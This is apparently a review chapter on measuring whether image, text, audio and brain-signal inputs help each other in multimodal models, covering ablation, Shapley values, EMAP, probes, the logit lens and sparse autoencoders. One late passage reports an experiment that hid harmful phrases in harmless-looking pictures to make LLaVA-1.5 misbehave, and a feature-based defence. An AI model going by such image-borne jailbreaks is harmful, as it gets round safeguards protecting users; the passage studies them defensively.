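Frank, Bugliarello and Elliott (2021), in *Vision-and-Language or Vision-for-Language?*, tested whether each modality helps the other in five image-text models initialized with the weights of the language model BERT. LXMERT and ViLBERT have separate streams for image and text, while VL-BERT, VisualBERT and UNITER process both as one sequence. None of them has a causal mask, so information can flow both ways between image and text. All five were then trained on Conceptual Captions, a collection of captioned images, partly by filling in hidden words and classifying hidden image regions. The test repeats these two tasks with the other modality present or absent.

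For vision → language, the experimenters hide a phrase in a caption, such as "a girl", and the model has to restore it. The loss is

$$L_{\text{text}}=-\sum_{i\in m}\log_2 P\left(w_i\mid w_{\setminus m},v\right),$$

where $m$ is the set of hidden positions, $w_{\setminus m}$ the remaining words and $v$ the image. A word to which the model gives a probability of one half costs one bit, and a word with a probability of one eighth costs three.

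For language → vision, they hide part of the picture. The models receive each picture as 36 rectangular regions from an object detector, which also assigns every region a probability for each of 1,601 object classes. With region $v_i$ hidden, the model has to reproduce the detector's probabilities $P_g$ from the caption $w$ and the rest of the picture. The loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

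$$L_{\text{image}}=\sum_{c}P_g(c)\,\log\frac{P_g(c)}{P\left(c\mid w,v_{\setminus m}\right)},$$

which is zero when the two sets of probabilities agree.

In each direction, the other modality is complete, missing only the part that corresponds to the hidden item, or missing entirely. The partial ablation requires knowing which phrase belongs to which region. In Flickr30k Entities, people have linked caption phrases to regions by hand. Frank and colleagues used a subset of 1,000 images with five captions each, which yields 14,433 test cases.

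Regions overlap, so removing the girl's own region may leave her visible in other regions. The usual measure of overlap divides the area that two regions share by the area they cover together. For a target of 10 by 10 pixels inside a region of 100 by 100, this measure is only 0.01, even though the large region contains the whole target. Frank and colleagues divided the shared area by the target's area instead, which gives 1 here, and used a threshold of 0.5 to decide which regions to remove.

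The experiment also needed a control without images. The original BERT had a loss of 7.44 bits on the hidden phrases, which fell to 5.39 bits after further training on the captions alone. About two bits of improvement came from learning how captions are worded, and anyone comparing the model trained with images to the original BERT would have mistaken that improvement for a benefit of vision.

The image-text models generally did better than the caption-trained BERT when they had the image. Removing the image raised their loss on the hidden words by up to 25%, with the largest increase for ViLBERT and the smallest for VisualBERT. Removing only the matching regions raised the loss much less, which is surprising if the models link words to the objects they name. Leakage from neighbouring regions was part of the reason, since removing the matching regions had a larger effect when a stricter threshold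 removed their neighbours too.

In the other direction, removing the matching phrase raised the divergence by 0.5% to 3%, and removing the entire caption raised it by 1% to 10%. These increases were statistically significant but small. The percentages refer to different tasks, so we can't conclude that vision helps language two and a half times as much as language helps vision. But using divergence for the image task doesn't explain the gap. Cross-entropy, the obvious alternative, equals the divergence plus a term that doesn't depend on the caption, so the same increase would be an even smaller percentage.

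Withholding the image gives better evidence of directed help than most of what attention maps provide. The model predicts a hidden word from the representation at that word's position, and image content can reach that position only by crossing from image to text. Ablation blocks all such paths at once, so it doesn't show in which layer the crossing happens. The 25% figure also overstates what the image adds. Without the image, the models did worse than the caption-trained BERT, which had the same words and had never received an image. Missing information can't explain that gap. The models had learned to rely on the image for predictions they could have learned to make from the text.

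### Why did the captions help so little?

Frank and colleagues tried several explanations for the weak effect of language on vision. The architecture alone is unlikely to be the cause, because all five models showed the same asymmetry, but it may influence the effect's size. LXMERT passes the image through five vision-only layers before any exchange with the text. It had the lowest divergence and was least affected by the loss of the caption. Those layers may be enough to predict a hidden region from its surroundings. ViLBERT has no such layers and relied most on the caption.

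Removing the caption still raised UNITER's loss by just 4% when the model learned to predict only the most likely class. This is evidence against a second possible explanation, that the training target made the surrounding regions very informative because neighbouring regions may have similar probabilities for the many unlikely classes. Starting from random weights instead of BERT's, or training on images first, changed the models' overall performance but not the effect of ablation. Hiding more of the overlapping regions during training did not make the models rely more on the text, although Jiasen Lu and colleagues had expected in 2020 that it would.

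That left the object labels. Frank and colleagues compared the detector's labels with the caption nouns in the 10,159 test cases where the noun was also one of the detector's class names. The detector's top class matched the noun in only 38% of these cases, and the noun was among its ten most likely classes in 75%. Many of the errors were between related classes, such as different words for people, but that makes little difference to a model in training. If the caption contains "girl" and the target is "woman", reading the caption doesn't help the model much.

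Frank and colleagues then tested the models against the nouns in the caption instead of the detector's labels. Although the right answer was now in the caption, most models still made almost no use of it. The same happened when they kept only cases where the detector had been right, so noise in the test labels did not explain the models' failure to use the caption. They suspect that noise during training kept the models from learning to do so, which fits the results. Confirming this would require training one of the models on clean labels and repeating the test, which they did not do.

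These five models are now dated, and it is unclear whether anyone has repeated both halves of the test on a model from 2025 or 2026. The language → vision half does not work on the image-first language models described earlier, because their image positions cannot attend to the question. It would work on a model such as Chameleon, which represents both images and text as discrete tokens, by comparing the loss on image tokens with and without a caption before them. The closest recent follow-up, *More Than Seeing* (2026), compares matched models that had different access to images during training, and contrasts this approach with blanking the image in one trained model. The comparison between matched models addresses a different sense of help, which is whether images helped the model learn.

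The direction of the asymmetry may not carry over either. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) reviews recent work and concludes that models which answer questions about images tend to make too little use of the image, while models that control robots tend to make too little use of the instruction. The older result therefore depended partly on the task, since a hidden noun in a caption is hard to guess without the picture, whereas many benchmark questions have a likely answer that follows from their wording.

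### Dividing the credit among modalities

The losses from removing each modality separately need not sum to the loss from removing them all. Suppose a network answers 25% of questions correctly with no input, 55% with audio, 60% with video and 80% with both. Starting from the full input, removing audio lowers accuracy by 20 points and removing video lowers it by 25, for a total of 45, but removing both lowers it by 55.

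*Shapley values*, which come from game theory, divide the whole amount. One adds the modalities one after another, notes how much each raises the performance, and averages over all possible orders. If $v(T)$ is the performance with only the modalities in $T$ present, and $M$ is the set of all modalities, then modality $a$ receives

$$\phi_a=\sum_{T\subseteq M\setminus\{a\}}\frac{|T|!\,(|M|-|T|-1)!}{|M|!}\Big[v(T\cup\{a\})-v(T)\Big].$$

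The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the modalities in $T$ come before $a$. In the example there are only two orders:

$$\phi_{\text{audio}}=\tfrac12\big[(55-25)+(80-60)\big]=25,\qquad
\phi_{\text{video}}=\tfrac12\big[(60-25)+(80-55)\big]=30 .$$

These add up to 55. One can also compute an interaction,

$$80-55-60+25=-10,$$

which means that each modality adds 10 points less when the other is already there. It is tempting to read this as overlap in what audio and video contain, but the sign can depend on the scale. If accuracy with both were 85%, the interaction would be −5 points of accuracy, yet slightly positive (+0.03) when computed from the logarithms of the odds. Whether two modalities contain the same information is a question for measures of redundancy and synergy.

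You can't tell from these numbers whether one stream helped the other, because they are calculated from only the four accuracies, and very different networks can produce the same four. One network might process sound and picture separately and add the two sets of scores at the end. Another might feed the picture into the sound stream and take its answer from there. Audio could be worth 25 points and video 30 in both networks, although only the second passes information between streams. The interaction doesn't reveal this either, because it is the same number for both directions and can arise entirely in the final step that combines the scores.

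*MM-SHAP* (2022) applies the same idea to single tokens. It measures how much each word and each patch of the image changes the model's output, and takes the text's share of the sum of absolute values:

$$\text{T-SHAP}=100\cdot\frac{\sum_{j\in\text{text}}|\phi_j|}{\sum_{j\in\text{text}}|\phi_j|+\sum_{j\in\text{image}}|\phi_j|}.$$

The image share is 100% minus the text share. Forty tokens have about a trillion subsets, so in practice researchers estimate the values from a sample of subsets. On VALSE, a benchmark where models must tell correct captions from subtly wrong ones, the text share was 62.4% for a version of the model ALBEF fine-tuned to answer questions and 56.0% for a version fine-tuned to find described objects.

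The score does not involve accuracy, which *MM-SHAP* treats as an advantage because the score can then describe a model that fails the task. The question-answering version of ALBEF failed by classifying every caption as wrong, so its 62.4% describes what influenced an output that was useless for telling the captions apart. Taking absolute values also hides any harm a modality does, as it did in the shares for speech recognisers.

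### Predictions without any interaction

In *Does my multimodal model learn cross-modal interactions?* (2020), Hessel and Lee asked how much of a model's accuracy depends on combining text and image, as opposed to judging each separately and adding up the results. Their method, EMAP, runs the trained model on every text paired with every image in the test set, including pairs that don't belong together. From the scores $f(t_j,v_k)$ it computes

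$$\hat f(t_i,v_i)=\frac1N\sum_{k}f(t_i,v_k)+\frac1N\sum_{j}f(t_j,v_i)-\frac1{N^2}\sum_{j,k}f(t_j,v_k).$$

Hessel and Lee approximate a model's score for a text-image pair by adding the text's average score over all images to the image's average score over all texts, then subtracting the overall average. They prove that no other sum of a text score and an image score comes closer to the original scores in squared error.

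Suppose the remarks "lovely weather" and "awful weather" are each paired with a photograph of sun and a photograph of rain. A model that judges mood might add one point for each cheerful text or picture and subtract one for each gloomy one. EMAP reproduces these scores exactly. A model that detects sarcasm should instead give +1 when text and picture agree and −1 when they clash. The scores for each text and each picture then average zero, so EMAP gives zero for all four pairs and its scores no longer distinguish the sarcastic ones.

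EMAP passes the corresponding checks on real models. It lowered LXMERT's accuracy from 70.3% to 40.5% on VQA2 and from 60.3% to 41.0% on GQA, two collections of questions about images whose designers had tried to make both inputs necessary. On six of seven classification tasks with posts from Instagram, Twitter and Reddit, EMAP changed the best model's score by at most 0.4 points, and the model and its EMAP version nearly always chose the same label.

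In one of the Twitter sentiment tasks, the best model reached 80.9% and a simple linear model 76.1%. The best model could multiply text and image features, but its EMAP version, which removes such interactions, still scored 80.7%. Its advantage therefore came almost entirely from better use of each modality separately. The exception among the seven tasks was one about how a tweet's text relates to its picture, where EMAP lowered the score from 53.4 to 51.0.

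Hessel and Lee caution that these results concern particular models on particular data, and that a model may need more examples to learn combinations. EMAP is also limited as a test of directed help, because it tests whether the output depends on a combination of modalities, wherever in the network the combining happens. For example, a text stream might receive a mood score from the image, add it to its own and pass on the sum. The prediction would be additive, so EMAP would not change it, even though the image had improved what the text stream computed. Two isolated streams can also produce a strong interaction if the last layer multiplies their outputs.

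### More accurate, with less credit for the brain signal

Alavi and Williamson (2026), in *MERIT*, applied Shapley values to identifying which talker a person is listening to, a task where it matters which input produces the answer. A hearing aid that could tell this from brain activity could amplify the right voice in a crowd. In their data, sixteen people each listened to one of four simultaneous talkers while instruments recorded electrical brain activity (EEG), gaze, head motion and the view in front of them. People tend to look at the person they listen to, so a network can do well by relying on gaze, but it would then fail for a driver who listens to a passenger while watching the road.

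They removed a recorded stream by shuffling it, so that each test case received the recording from another case but kept its own four candidate voices and its own correct answer. Shuffling the answers instead would have hidden a serious problem. The sound of the attended voice differed slightly from the others, apparently because of how the creators of the data had adjusted the loudness. An existing network reached 49.9% accuracy on the unprocessed voices, twice the chance level, and not one of its decisions changed when Alavi and Williamson shuffled the EEG. They therefore processed the four voices to remove such clues, and computed exact Shapley values from all 32 subsets of five streams:

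| | EEG alone | All five streams |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.692 | 0.817 |
| Accuracy with every stream shuffled | 0.294 | 0.273 |
| Credit: EEG | 0.397 | 0.222 |
| Credit: image of what the listener looks at | – | 0.287 |
| Credit: gaze, head motion and scene motion together | – | 0.036 |

Adding streams raised accuracy by 12.6 points, but the EEG's contribution fell by almost half. Shuffling all five streams at once would not have revealed this drop, because the total contribution rose from 0.397 to 0.544. Alavi and Williamson conclude that the larger network relies less on EEG.

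That may be true, but the fall in credit does not establish it. Suppose the larger network decodes the EEG exactly as well as before, with a contribution of 0.40, and that the other four streams, treated as one, reach 0.50 without it. With a total of 0.54, the EEG's credit is

$$\tfrac12\big[0.40+(0.54-0.50)\big]=0.22,$$

which is the measured value. The figure of 0.50 isn't far-fetched, because the image of what the listener looks at contributed 0.46 by itself even in windows of two seconds. The EEG can lose credit simply because another stream often gives the same answer. The larger network's accuracy with only the EEG intact is the number that would distinguish the two explanations.

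The network also shows that a modality can get credit without helping another. Each of the five recordings has its own encoder, and the network combines their scores only at the end, so the 0.287 for the image can't mean that it improved the processing of the EEG.

Even when the EEG recording improves the result, the improvement may not come from brain activity. On two other public datasets, the part of the network that compares EEG with speech chose between two candidates with more than 81% accuracy, but it was just as accurate when it could use only EEG from before the sound. A brain response has to come after the sound, so Alavi and Williamson do not count these results as brain decoding.

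### Whose content, at whose positions?

In *Scaling Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Brain Encoding*, Ying, Sun and colleagues (2026) also recorded where in the network each modality's content ended up. They adapted Qwen3-Omni, a language model that accepts video, sound and text, to predict brain scans of four people watching the series *Friends*. After layer 32, a linear readout predicts the activity of 1,000 brain regions from the representations at the video, audio and text positions. By then attention has mixed the modalities, so an audio position may hold video content.

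The readout is linear, which makes the prediction a sum of three parts, one for each kind of position. Ying and colleagues ran the network with all eight subsets of the three inputs and computed Shapley values for each part separately. The result is a 3 × 3 matrix whose entry $(i,j)$ is the contribution of input modality $j$ through the positions of modality $i$. On the diagonal, each modality acts through its own positions. The other entries record content that has crossed over, as a percentage of the prediction:

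| | Before adaptation | After adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| Video content at audio positions | 5.0 | 7.5 |
| Audio content at video positions | 1.1 | 3.9 |
| Text content at audio positions | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Audio content at text positions | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| All crossed content | 8.9 | 15.3 |

Unlike ordinary Shapley values, the matrix distinguishes the contribution of video content at audio positions from that of audio content at video positions. In the adapted model, the first contributed about twice as much to the prediction as the second. Token order might account for some of this difference. If the video tokens for each moment precede the audio tokens, the causal mask lets audio positions attend to the current video, while video positions can attend only to earlier audio.

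The matrix still records transfer and use, which is less than help. Video content could pass through the audio positions without improving anything that the network computes about the sound. The percentages are also shares of the prediction, whether or not the prediction is right. For a contribution $\phi$, a prediction $\hat y$ and the measured brain activity $y$, Ying and colleagues distinguish

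$$\frac{\operatorname{cov}(\phi,\hat y)}{\operatorname{var}(\hat y)}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{\operatorname{cov}(\phi,y)}{\sigma_{\hat y}\,\sigma_y}.$$

The left-hand quantity is the share. The right-hand quantity measures how closely the contribution follows the measured brain activity, and its values add up to the correlation between predicted and measured activity. The 7.5% is a share, so it could include video content that made the prediction worse.

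The result also depends on the readout. A more flexible readout that draws on more tokens raised the measured crossed content in the unadapted model from 8.9% to 11.9%. The language model was the same in both cases, so the difference came from what the readout extracted. A low entry in the matrix can therefore mean that content never crossed, or that it crossed and the readout did not use it.

### What to put in place of the missing input

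Most networks expect some input for every modality, so removing one usually means replacing it. Frank and colleagues replaced image regions with the average region and words with the token that marks a hidden word. Ying and colleagues also used averages, which kept the number, order and timing of the tokens. Averaging removes the content but may produce an input unlike anything in the training data. For example, no photograph consists of 36 regions with identical features. The model's errors may therefore be partly due to the unusual input rather than the missing content.

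*Using Perspectival Words Is Harder Than Vocabulary Words for Humans* (2025) shows how much the replacement can matter. One of its tasks concerns possessive words, such as "mine", whose meaning depends on who is speaking. Accuracy without the picture was:

| | No image | Empty image |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.703 | 0.633 |
| Gemma-3 | 0.657 | 0.633 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 0.391 | 0.422 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 0.344 | 0.273 |
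| InternVL2.5-4B | 0.000 | 0.141 |

Neither replacement contains the scene, but the scores they produce differ by up to 14 points, and which one gives the higher score varies. The smallest model's score of exactly zero suggests that it stopped giving answers of the expected kind, so we can learn little from that score about how the model uses pictures.

Shuffling avoids strange inputs because every replacement is a real recording or photograph, but it adds wrong content as well as removing the right content. Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Vision-Language Models Process Conflicting Information Across Modalities?*, gave models an image of a dog with the caption "A photo of a cat" and asked what one of the two showed. Models often favoured one modality regardless of which one the question was about, and the favoured modality varied between models. In a model that favours images, a wrong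 image can therefore reduce performance more than a missing one. The same effect may have lowered the EEG's measured contribution in the hearing experiment, because when the EEG was intact and the view was shuffled, the view could point to the wrong talker and override correct information from the EEG.

Comparing results from two different replacements for the withheld modality takes little extra work and helps check whether the findings depend on the replacement. Ying and colleagues first used averages, then repeated their analysis with material from other episodes. The two maps of modality shares across the brain correlated at 0.994, and the same modality dominated in 98.2% of regions, so the choice of replacement hardly affected the relative importance of the modalities in their case.

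Researchers can also set inputs to zero during training, so that a later test with zeros doesn't give the network a new kind of input. d'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues (2025) did this with randomly chosen modalities when training *TRIBE*, another network that predicts brain activity. However, this training also discourages the network from depending heavily on one modality, so the test measures a different network from the one that ordinary training would have produced.

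Without such preparation, removing a modality can lower performance by much more than the missing information accounts for. In *Lluna*, Bai, Luo and colleagues (2026) combined separately trained models for different modalities and found that, when some inputs were missing, the combination could become less accurate than one of those models working alone with its input intact. In the brain-scan experiment, removing the sound from the finished network lowered its score by 0.0665, while a network trained without sound from the start scored only 0.0232 below the full network.

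Overlap between modalities causes the opposite error. If audio or video alone is enough for 80% accuracy and both together also give 80%, removing either one doesn't lower accuracy, and the network seems to rely on neither. Shapley values would split the credit equally. Ying and colleagues found a similar effect with the dialogue transcript. Removing it lowered the score by only 0.0103, but the transcript alone reached 0.0994, about 30% of the full score. The soundtrack contained the same words, so the transcript's value showed only in runs without sound.

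## Decoding what a transferred representation contains

Ying and colleagues could measure how much video content reached the audio positions of Qwen3-Omni, but not what that content was about, such as faces, a change of scene or the words on a sign. To find that out, researchers have to decode the representations. A linear probe tests for a property that the researcher has chosen in advance. The logit lens turns a representation into words, and a sparse autoencoder breaks it into parts that nobody specified beforehand. All of these methods can show that content is present at a position, but showing that it came from another modality, or that the network uses it, requires further experiments.

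### Linear probes

A *linear probe* is a small classifier that a researcher trains on a network's representations while the network itself stays fixed. From a representation $h$ it computes the probability of each value $c$ of some property,

$$p(c\mid h)=\operatorname{softmax}(Wh+b)_c ,$$

and training changes only $W$ and $b$. Researchers keep the probe this simple so that it can't do much work of its own. A deep classifier might compute the property from raw ingredients, and its success would then tell us little about what the network had computed.

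In an image-first language model, a probe can give fairly direct evidence of transfer. Suppose the question is "Where is the car parked?" and a probe on the token "car" predicts the car's colour correctly in 80% of new cases. The question doesn't mention the colour, so it must have come from the image, unless the wording of some questions hints at it, for instance by mentioning a taxi. To check for such hints, one trains a second probe on the same token in runs without the picture. If the second probe beats chance, only the difference in accuracy between the two counts as transferred content. A probe on the image tokens would not be evidence of transfer, because they contain the colour from the start.

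A probe picks up whatever separates the classes in its training data, which may not be the intended property. In *Decomposing multimodal embedding spaces with group-sparse autoencoders*, Kaushik, Barch and Fanelli (2026) trained a probe to detect blonde hair from the final vectors, or *embeddings*, that CLIP's image encoder produces for photographs of celebrities. OpenAI trained CLIP's image and text encoders to give matching pictures and captions similar embeddings. When Kaushik et al. broke the probe's weights down into named concepts, phrases with "girl" and "woman" ranked high, because blonde hair and gender are correlated in those photographs. If such a probe detects "blonde hair" at a text position, it might be detecting gender instead.

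### The logit lens, and neurons that turn pictures into words

A language model ends by multiplying the last layer's representation by an output matrix $W_d$, which gives one score, or *logit*, per vocabulary token. The *logit lens*, which a blogger writing as nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies the same step to the representation $h^{\ell}$ at an earlier layer $\ell$:

$$\operatorname{softmax}(W_d\,h^{\ell}).$$

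The logit lens needs no training or predefined list of properties. Researchers have used it to look for sound-related words in audiovisual models. But it assumes that earlier layers use the same directions for the same words as the last layer. When that assumption fails, the lens produces nonsense even if the representation contains a lot of information.

In *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers*, Schwettmann, Chowdhury and colleagues (2023) found a similar problem at the input to a language model. They studied GPT-J, trained only on text, connected to an image encoder trained without text. A single linear map, trained on captioning, converted the encoder's output for each picture into 196 vectors in GPT-J's token embedding space. The researchers scored how well the five vocabulary tokens nearest to each vector described the picture. These tokens scored 19.17, about the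 same as the 19.22 for random vectors, while GPT-J's captions scored 23.62.

They concluded that the translation into words happens inside the language model. The result also shows that decoding vectors by their nearest tokens can miss information they contain. GPT-J had no other source of information about the picture, so whatever it wrote correctly in its captions must have been present in those 196 vectors, even though the nearest tokens did not reveal it.

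*Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers* looks for the translation from image to text in the sub-layers that process each position separately. In GPT-J, these sub-layers contain 16,384 *neurons* in each of the 28 layers. A neuron computes one number per position, and the layer adds a fixed vector to the representation in proportion to that number. Decoding this vector with the output matrix shows which words the neuron makes more likely. For example, neuron 2019 in layer 14 was active on the parts of pictures showing horses, and its vector decoded to "horses", "racing", "ponies" and "ridden". The paper calls such units *multimodal neurons*.

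They selected these neurons by an attribution score for a word $c$ in the caption,

$$g_{k,c}=Z_k\,\frac{\partial y_c}{\partial Z_k},$$

where $Z_k$ is the neuron's activation and $y_c$ the logit of the word. This roughly estimates how far the logit would fall if the neuron were silent. Among the 100 highest-scoring neurons for each picture, about half decoded to mostly English words, and most of the top scorers lay in layers 5 to 10.

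Schwettmann and colleagues then silenced the 6,400 top-scoring neurons, about 1.4% of all neurons in the same layers, which cut the probability of the caption word by 80% on average. Silencing up to 6,400 random neurons in those layers hardly changed it. The caption therefore depended on the top-scoring neurons. But these had been chosen for their estimated effect on that very word, so random neurons were a weak control. The same neurons might matter just as much when GPT-J writes "horse" after a sentence about a racecourse. If so, they would be general horse neurons that pictures can also activate, rather than neurons that translate between modalities. Repeating the test with text prompts would distinguish between these two explanations.

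Gabriel Goh and colleagues had already found neurons in CLIP's image encoder in 2021 that respond to images and text with similar meanings, but CLIP had learned from matched image-text pairs. A link between the modalities was more surprising in a model that had never received images. *Finding and Editing Multi-Modal Neurons in Pre-Trained Transformers* (2023) and *Identifying Multi-modal Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers via Two-stage Filtering* (2025) continued the search for such neurons. However, a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to tell what it represents.

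### Sparse autoencoders

A *sparse autoencoder* looks for better units. It rewrites a representation $x$ as a much longer list of numbers $f$, most of them zero, and then rebuilds $x$ from the list. In the form that *SAE++* (2026) applies to layers of multimodal language models,

$$f=\sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x-b)\big),\qquad \hat x=W_{\text{dec}}f+b .$$

The function $\sigma$ produces the zeros, in the simplest case by replacing every negative number with zero. Each entry of $f$ is the activation of one *feature*, and the matching column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is that feature's direction. Together, these columns form the *dictionary*. A common training loss is

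$$\mathcal L=\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_j|f_j| .$$

The first term penalises poor reconstruction and the second penalises activation, with $\lambda$ setting the balance. Other versions drop the second term and keep only the $K$ largest activations. Kaushik and colleagues turned CLIP embeddings of 512 numbers into 8,192 features, at most 32 of which could be active at once. Researchers interpret a feature by looking at the inputs that activate it most.

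The dictionary an autoencoder learns depends partly on chance. In *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*, Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025) trained five autoencoders with 4,096 features each on the same data, changing only the random starting point. When they paired the most similar features across dictionaries, the average similarity was 0.16. The average was 0.92 for the 512 most active features, which accounted for about 99% of all activation. A finding that rests on a rare feature, such as one for yaks, may therefore not reappear if the autoencoder is retrained.

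### Scoring features by modality

Papadimitriou and colleagues score each feature by the share of its average activation that comes from images:

$$s_j=\frac{\mathbb E_{\text{image}}[f_j]}{\mathbb E_{\text{image}}[f_j]+\mathbb E_{\text{text}}[f_j]} .$$

If a feature is equally strong whenever it is active, its activation rates are enough to compute the score. For three invented features:

| Feature | Active on images | Active on captions | Score | Reading |
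|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stripes | 9% | 1% | 0.90 | mostly image |
| Exclamations | 0.4% | 7.6% | 0.05 | mostly text |
| Dogs | 5% | 5% | 0.50 | shared |

Strength also counts. If the dog feature were twice as strong for images, its score would be 0.67 with the same rates.

A feature can score 0.50 without representing the same thing in both modalities. For example, it might respond to photographs of dogs and to captions about weddings. Testing the feature on matched image-caption pairs can reveal whether this is the case. If it is active on 5% of images and 5% of captions, and the responses are unrelated, it will be active on both members of about 25 out of 10,000 pairs. A feature that represents dogs in both modalities should be active on both members of several hundred.

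Papadimitriou and colleagues applied the score to CLIP and three similar models, SigLIP, SigLIP2 and AIMv2, using 600,000 embeddings of pictures and captions from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes. In all four models, almost all the activation belonged to features that were active for only one modality. This is odd for models that are good at matching pictures with captions. They found a partial answer in pairs of features, such as an image feature for surfboards and several text features for related descriptions. Their *bridge score* for image feature $i$ and text feature $j$ is

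$$B_{ij}=\mathbb E\big[f_i^{\text{image}}f_j^{\text{text}}\big]\cdot\cos(d_i,d_j),$$

where the average runs over matched pairs and $d_i$ and $d_j$ are the feature directions. It is high when two features are active on the same pairs and also point in similar directions.

The autoencoder's cutoff can also make a shared direction look like a single-modality one. Suppose the direction for "red" responds with 0.30 to a photograph and 0.28 to its caption. If the autoencoder keeps only responses above 0.29, the feature is active only for the photograph. Papadimitriou and colleagues tested the directions without the cutoff by using each one to classify embeddings as image or text. A substantial number did little better than guessing, although their features were active almost exclusively for one modality. Anyone scoring features by modality should therefore also check the responses before the cutoff.

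Yan, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Cross-Modal Alignment*, describe most features of CLIP as shared. They scored the 1,024 entries of CLIP's own embeddings, without an autoencoder, by averaging

$$\frac{|z^{\text{image}}|}{|z^{\text{image}}|+|z^{\text{text}}|}$$

over more than 10,000 pairs. They called an entry image-dominant or text-dominant if its score lay more than one standard deviation above or below the mean of all entries, and cross-modal otherwise. These cutoffs are relative. With a mean of 0.60 and a standard deviation of 0.05, an entry with a score of 0.54 counts as text-dominant even though it responds more to images.

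The counts in the paper's deletion test are also hard to reconcile with this rule. The test lists 426 image-dominant, 554 text-dominant and only 44 cross-modal entries. Under the rule, 980 of the 1,024 scores would lie more than one standard deviation from the mean. That would require nearly all of the scores to fall in two tight clusters just past the cutoffs, but the paper describes CLIP's scores as a spectrum. Perhaps the deletion test used different cutoffs.

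The test itself gave weak results. They set one group of entries to zero and trained a classifier on the rest:

| Entries removed | Image classification | Text classification |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.6% | 71.3% |
| 426 image-dominant | 75.0% | 70.2% |
| 426 random | 75.7% | 69.4% |
| 554 text-dominant | 76.0% | 68.3% |
| 554 random | 75.6% | 69.3% |

The differences are in the expected direction, but removing the "right" group lowered performance by only 0.7 to 1.0 points more than removing random entries. Most of the information the classifier used was evidently spread over many entries.

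The groups differed more clearly in another experiment by Yan and colleagues, who hid harmful phrases in harmless-looking pictures and got the language model LLaVA-1.5 to misbehave in 73.3% of attempts. When they adjusted the pictures so that one group of features matched those of a harmless picture, the success rate fell to 62.7% for image-dominant features, 54.3% for random ones, 35.4% for cross-modal ones and 24.9% for text-dominant ones. So the features labelled text-dominant carried much of the harmful content, although it had arrived in a picture. The label describes what a feature responds to on average, and is weak evidence of which modality supplied its content on a given input.

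### When the dictionary splits or merges a concept

Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Concept, Different Directions*, propose that autoencoders find so few shared features because the same concept can have different directions in image and text embeddings. They trained separate autoencoders on the two kinds of embedding and looked for features that were active on the same image-text pairs. In CLIP, an image feature and a text feature for baseball had a correlation of 0.67, but the cosine between their directions was only 0.58.

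Suppose a single autoencoder has to represent both directions. If their cosine is $\rho$, the best single dictionary entry lies halfway between them and misses a fraction $(1-\rho)/2$ of the squared length of each, which is 21% for baseball. Two entries would miss nothing, so an autoencoder with enough entries splits the concept into an image feature and a text feature. One with too few merges nearby directions, which may belong to different concepts. Pooled training can therefore hide shared content and also create features that only appear to be shared.

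Some of the measured distance may come from training two autoencoders independently, given how much dictionaries vary between runs on identical data. The distance between two dictionaries trained on the same images would provide a baseline.

Lee and colleagues' remedy is to keep the dictionaries separate and match their features afterwards by correlation on paired data. They tested this by using feature activations to find the right caption for a picture and the right picture for a caption:

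| Autoencoder | Reconstruction error | Right caption ranked first | Right picture ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| One for both modalities | 0.090 | 6.1% | 3.4% |
| One for both, with a loss that rewards shared features | 0.105 | 7.1% | 4.3% |
| Separate, unmatched | 0.089 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Separate, matched | 0.089 | 16.0% | 11.4% |

They also picked the text feature for each of 80 kinds of object, added the direction of its matched image feature to pictures without that object, and searched for similar pictures. This retrieved pictures with the object more reliably than the other methods did, so many of the matches seem to link features for the same concept. But the method assigns a partner to every active feature, even one with no counterpart, and it can pair surfboards with waves because the two often appear together. Repeating the matching on shuffled pairs would show how much correlation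 arises by chance.

The loss that rewards shared features comes from Kaushik and colleagues. For the activations $z$ and $w$ of a matched picture and caption, it adds

$$\sum_j\sqrt{z_j^2+w_j^2}$$

to the reconstruction error. If picture and caption both activate the same feature with strength 1, this costs 1.41, while activating two different features costs 2. Together with a masking step during training, it raised accuracy on the ten classes of CIFAR-10 from 65.7% to 84.2%, using only feature activations to match pictures with class names. CLIP's full embeddings reach 91.6%. For CLAP, a counterpart of CLIP for sound and text, the loss alone raised accuracy on music genres from 37.6% to 70.5%, almost the level of the full embeddings.

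These features are clearly more useful across modalities, but their number is not evidence about CLIP, because the autoencoder was trained with a loss that rewards such features. Kaushik and colleagues prove that if a completely split dictionary describes a set of positively correlated pairs, adding one entry per pair is enough to describe them so that every picture shares active features with its caption. The same embeddings can therefore be described with no shared features or with many.

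### Features inside language models

A feature shared by CLIP's image and text encoders shows that training led them to represent similar content similarly. Even a perfect shared feature would not show transfer between the streams, because the encoders run separately and an image's embedding is the same with or without a caption. Finding transfer requires looking inside a model where the streams interact.

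In *SAE-V*, Lou, Li and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on the internal representations of two multimodal models, LLaVA-NeXT-7B and Chameleon-7B, using 100,000 samples of mixed images and text. An autoencoder trained only on text was nearly useless for Chameleon. It activated an average of about 24,758 features per token, compared with 50 for the one trained on mixed data, and its reconstructions were less accurate than setting all the representations to zero. So if an autoencoder trained only on text finds no image content in a representation, the content may still be there.

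A feature's *cross-modal weight* is the average cosine similarity between the representations of the text tokens and image tokens that activate it most. Because these tokens all strongly activate the same feature, their representations necessarily share a component. A high weight is more informative if it exceeds the similarity between tokens that activate some arbitrary shared feature equally strongly.

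In one test, Lou and colleagues ranked image patches by their features and kept only the top quarter. Classification accuracy on ImageNet stayed near 70% with three of the four ranking methods. One of these three used the cross-modal weights, but the other two counted or summed active features without regard to text. Accuracy fell further with the fourth method, which counted features active on both image and text tokens. So the features identify informative patches, but whether they are shared between image and text has little to do with it.

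They also used the weights to select training data. LLaVA-NeXT scored 8% higher on a benchmark after training on the best fifth of a preference dataset than after training on all of it. This improvement doesn't show that any feature moved from one modality to the other.

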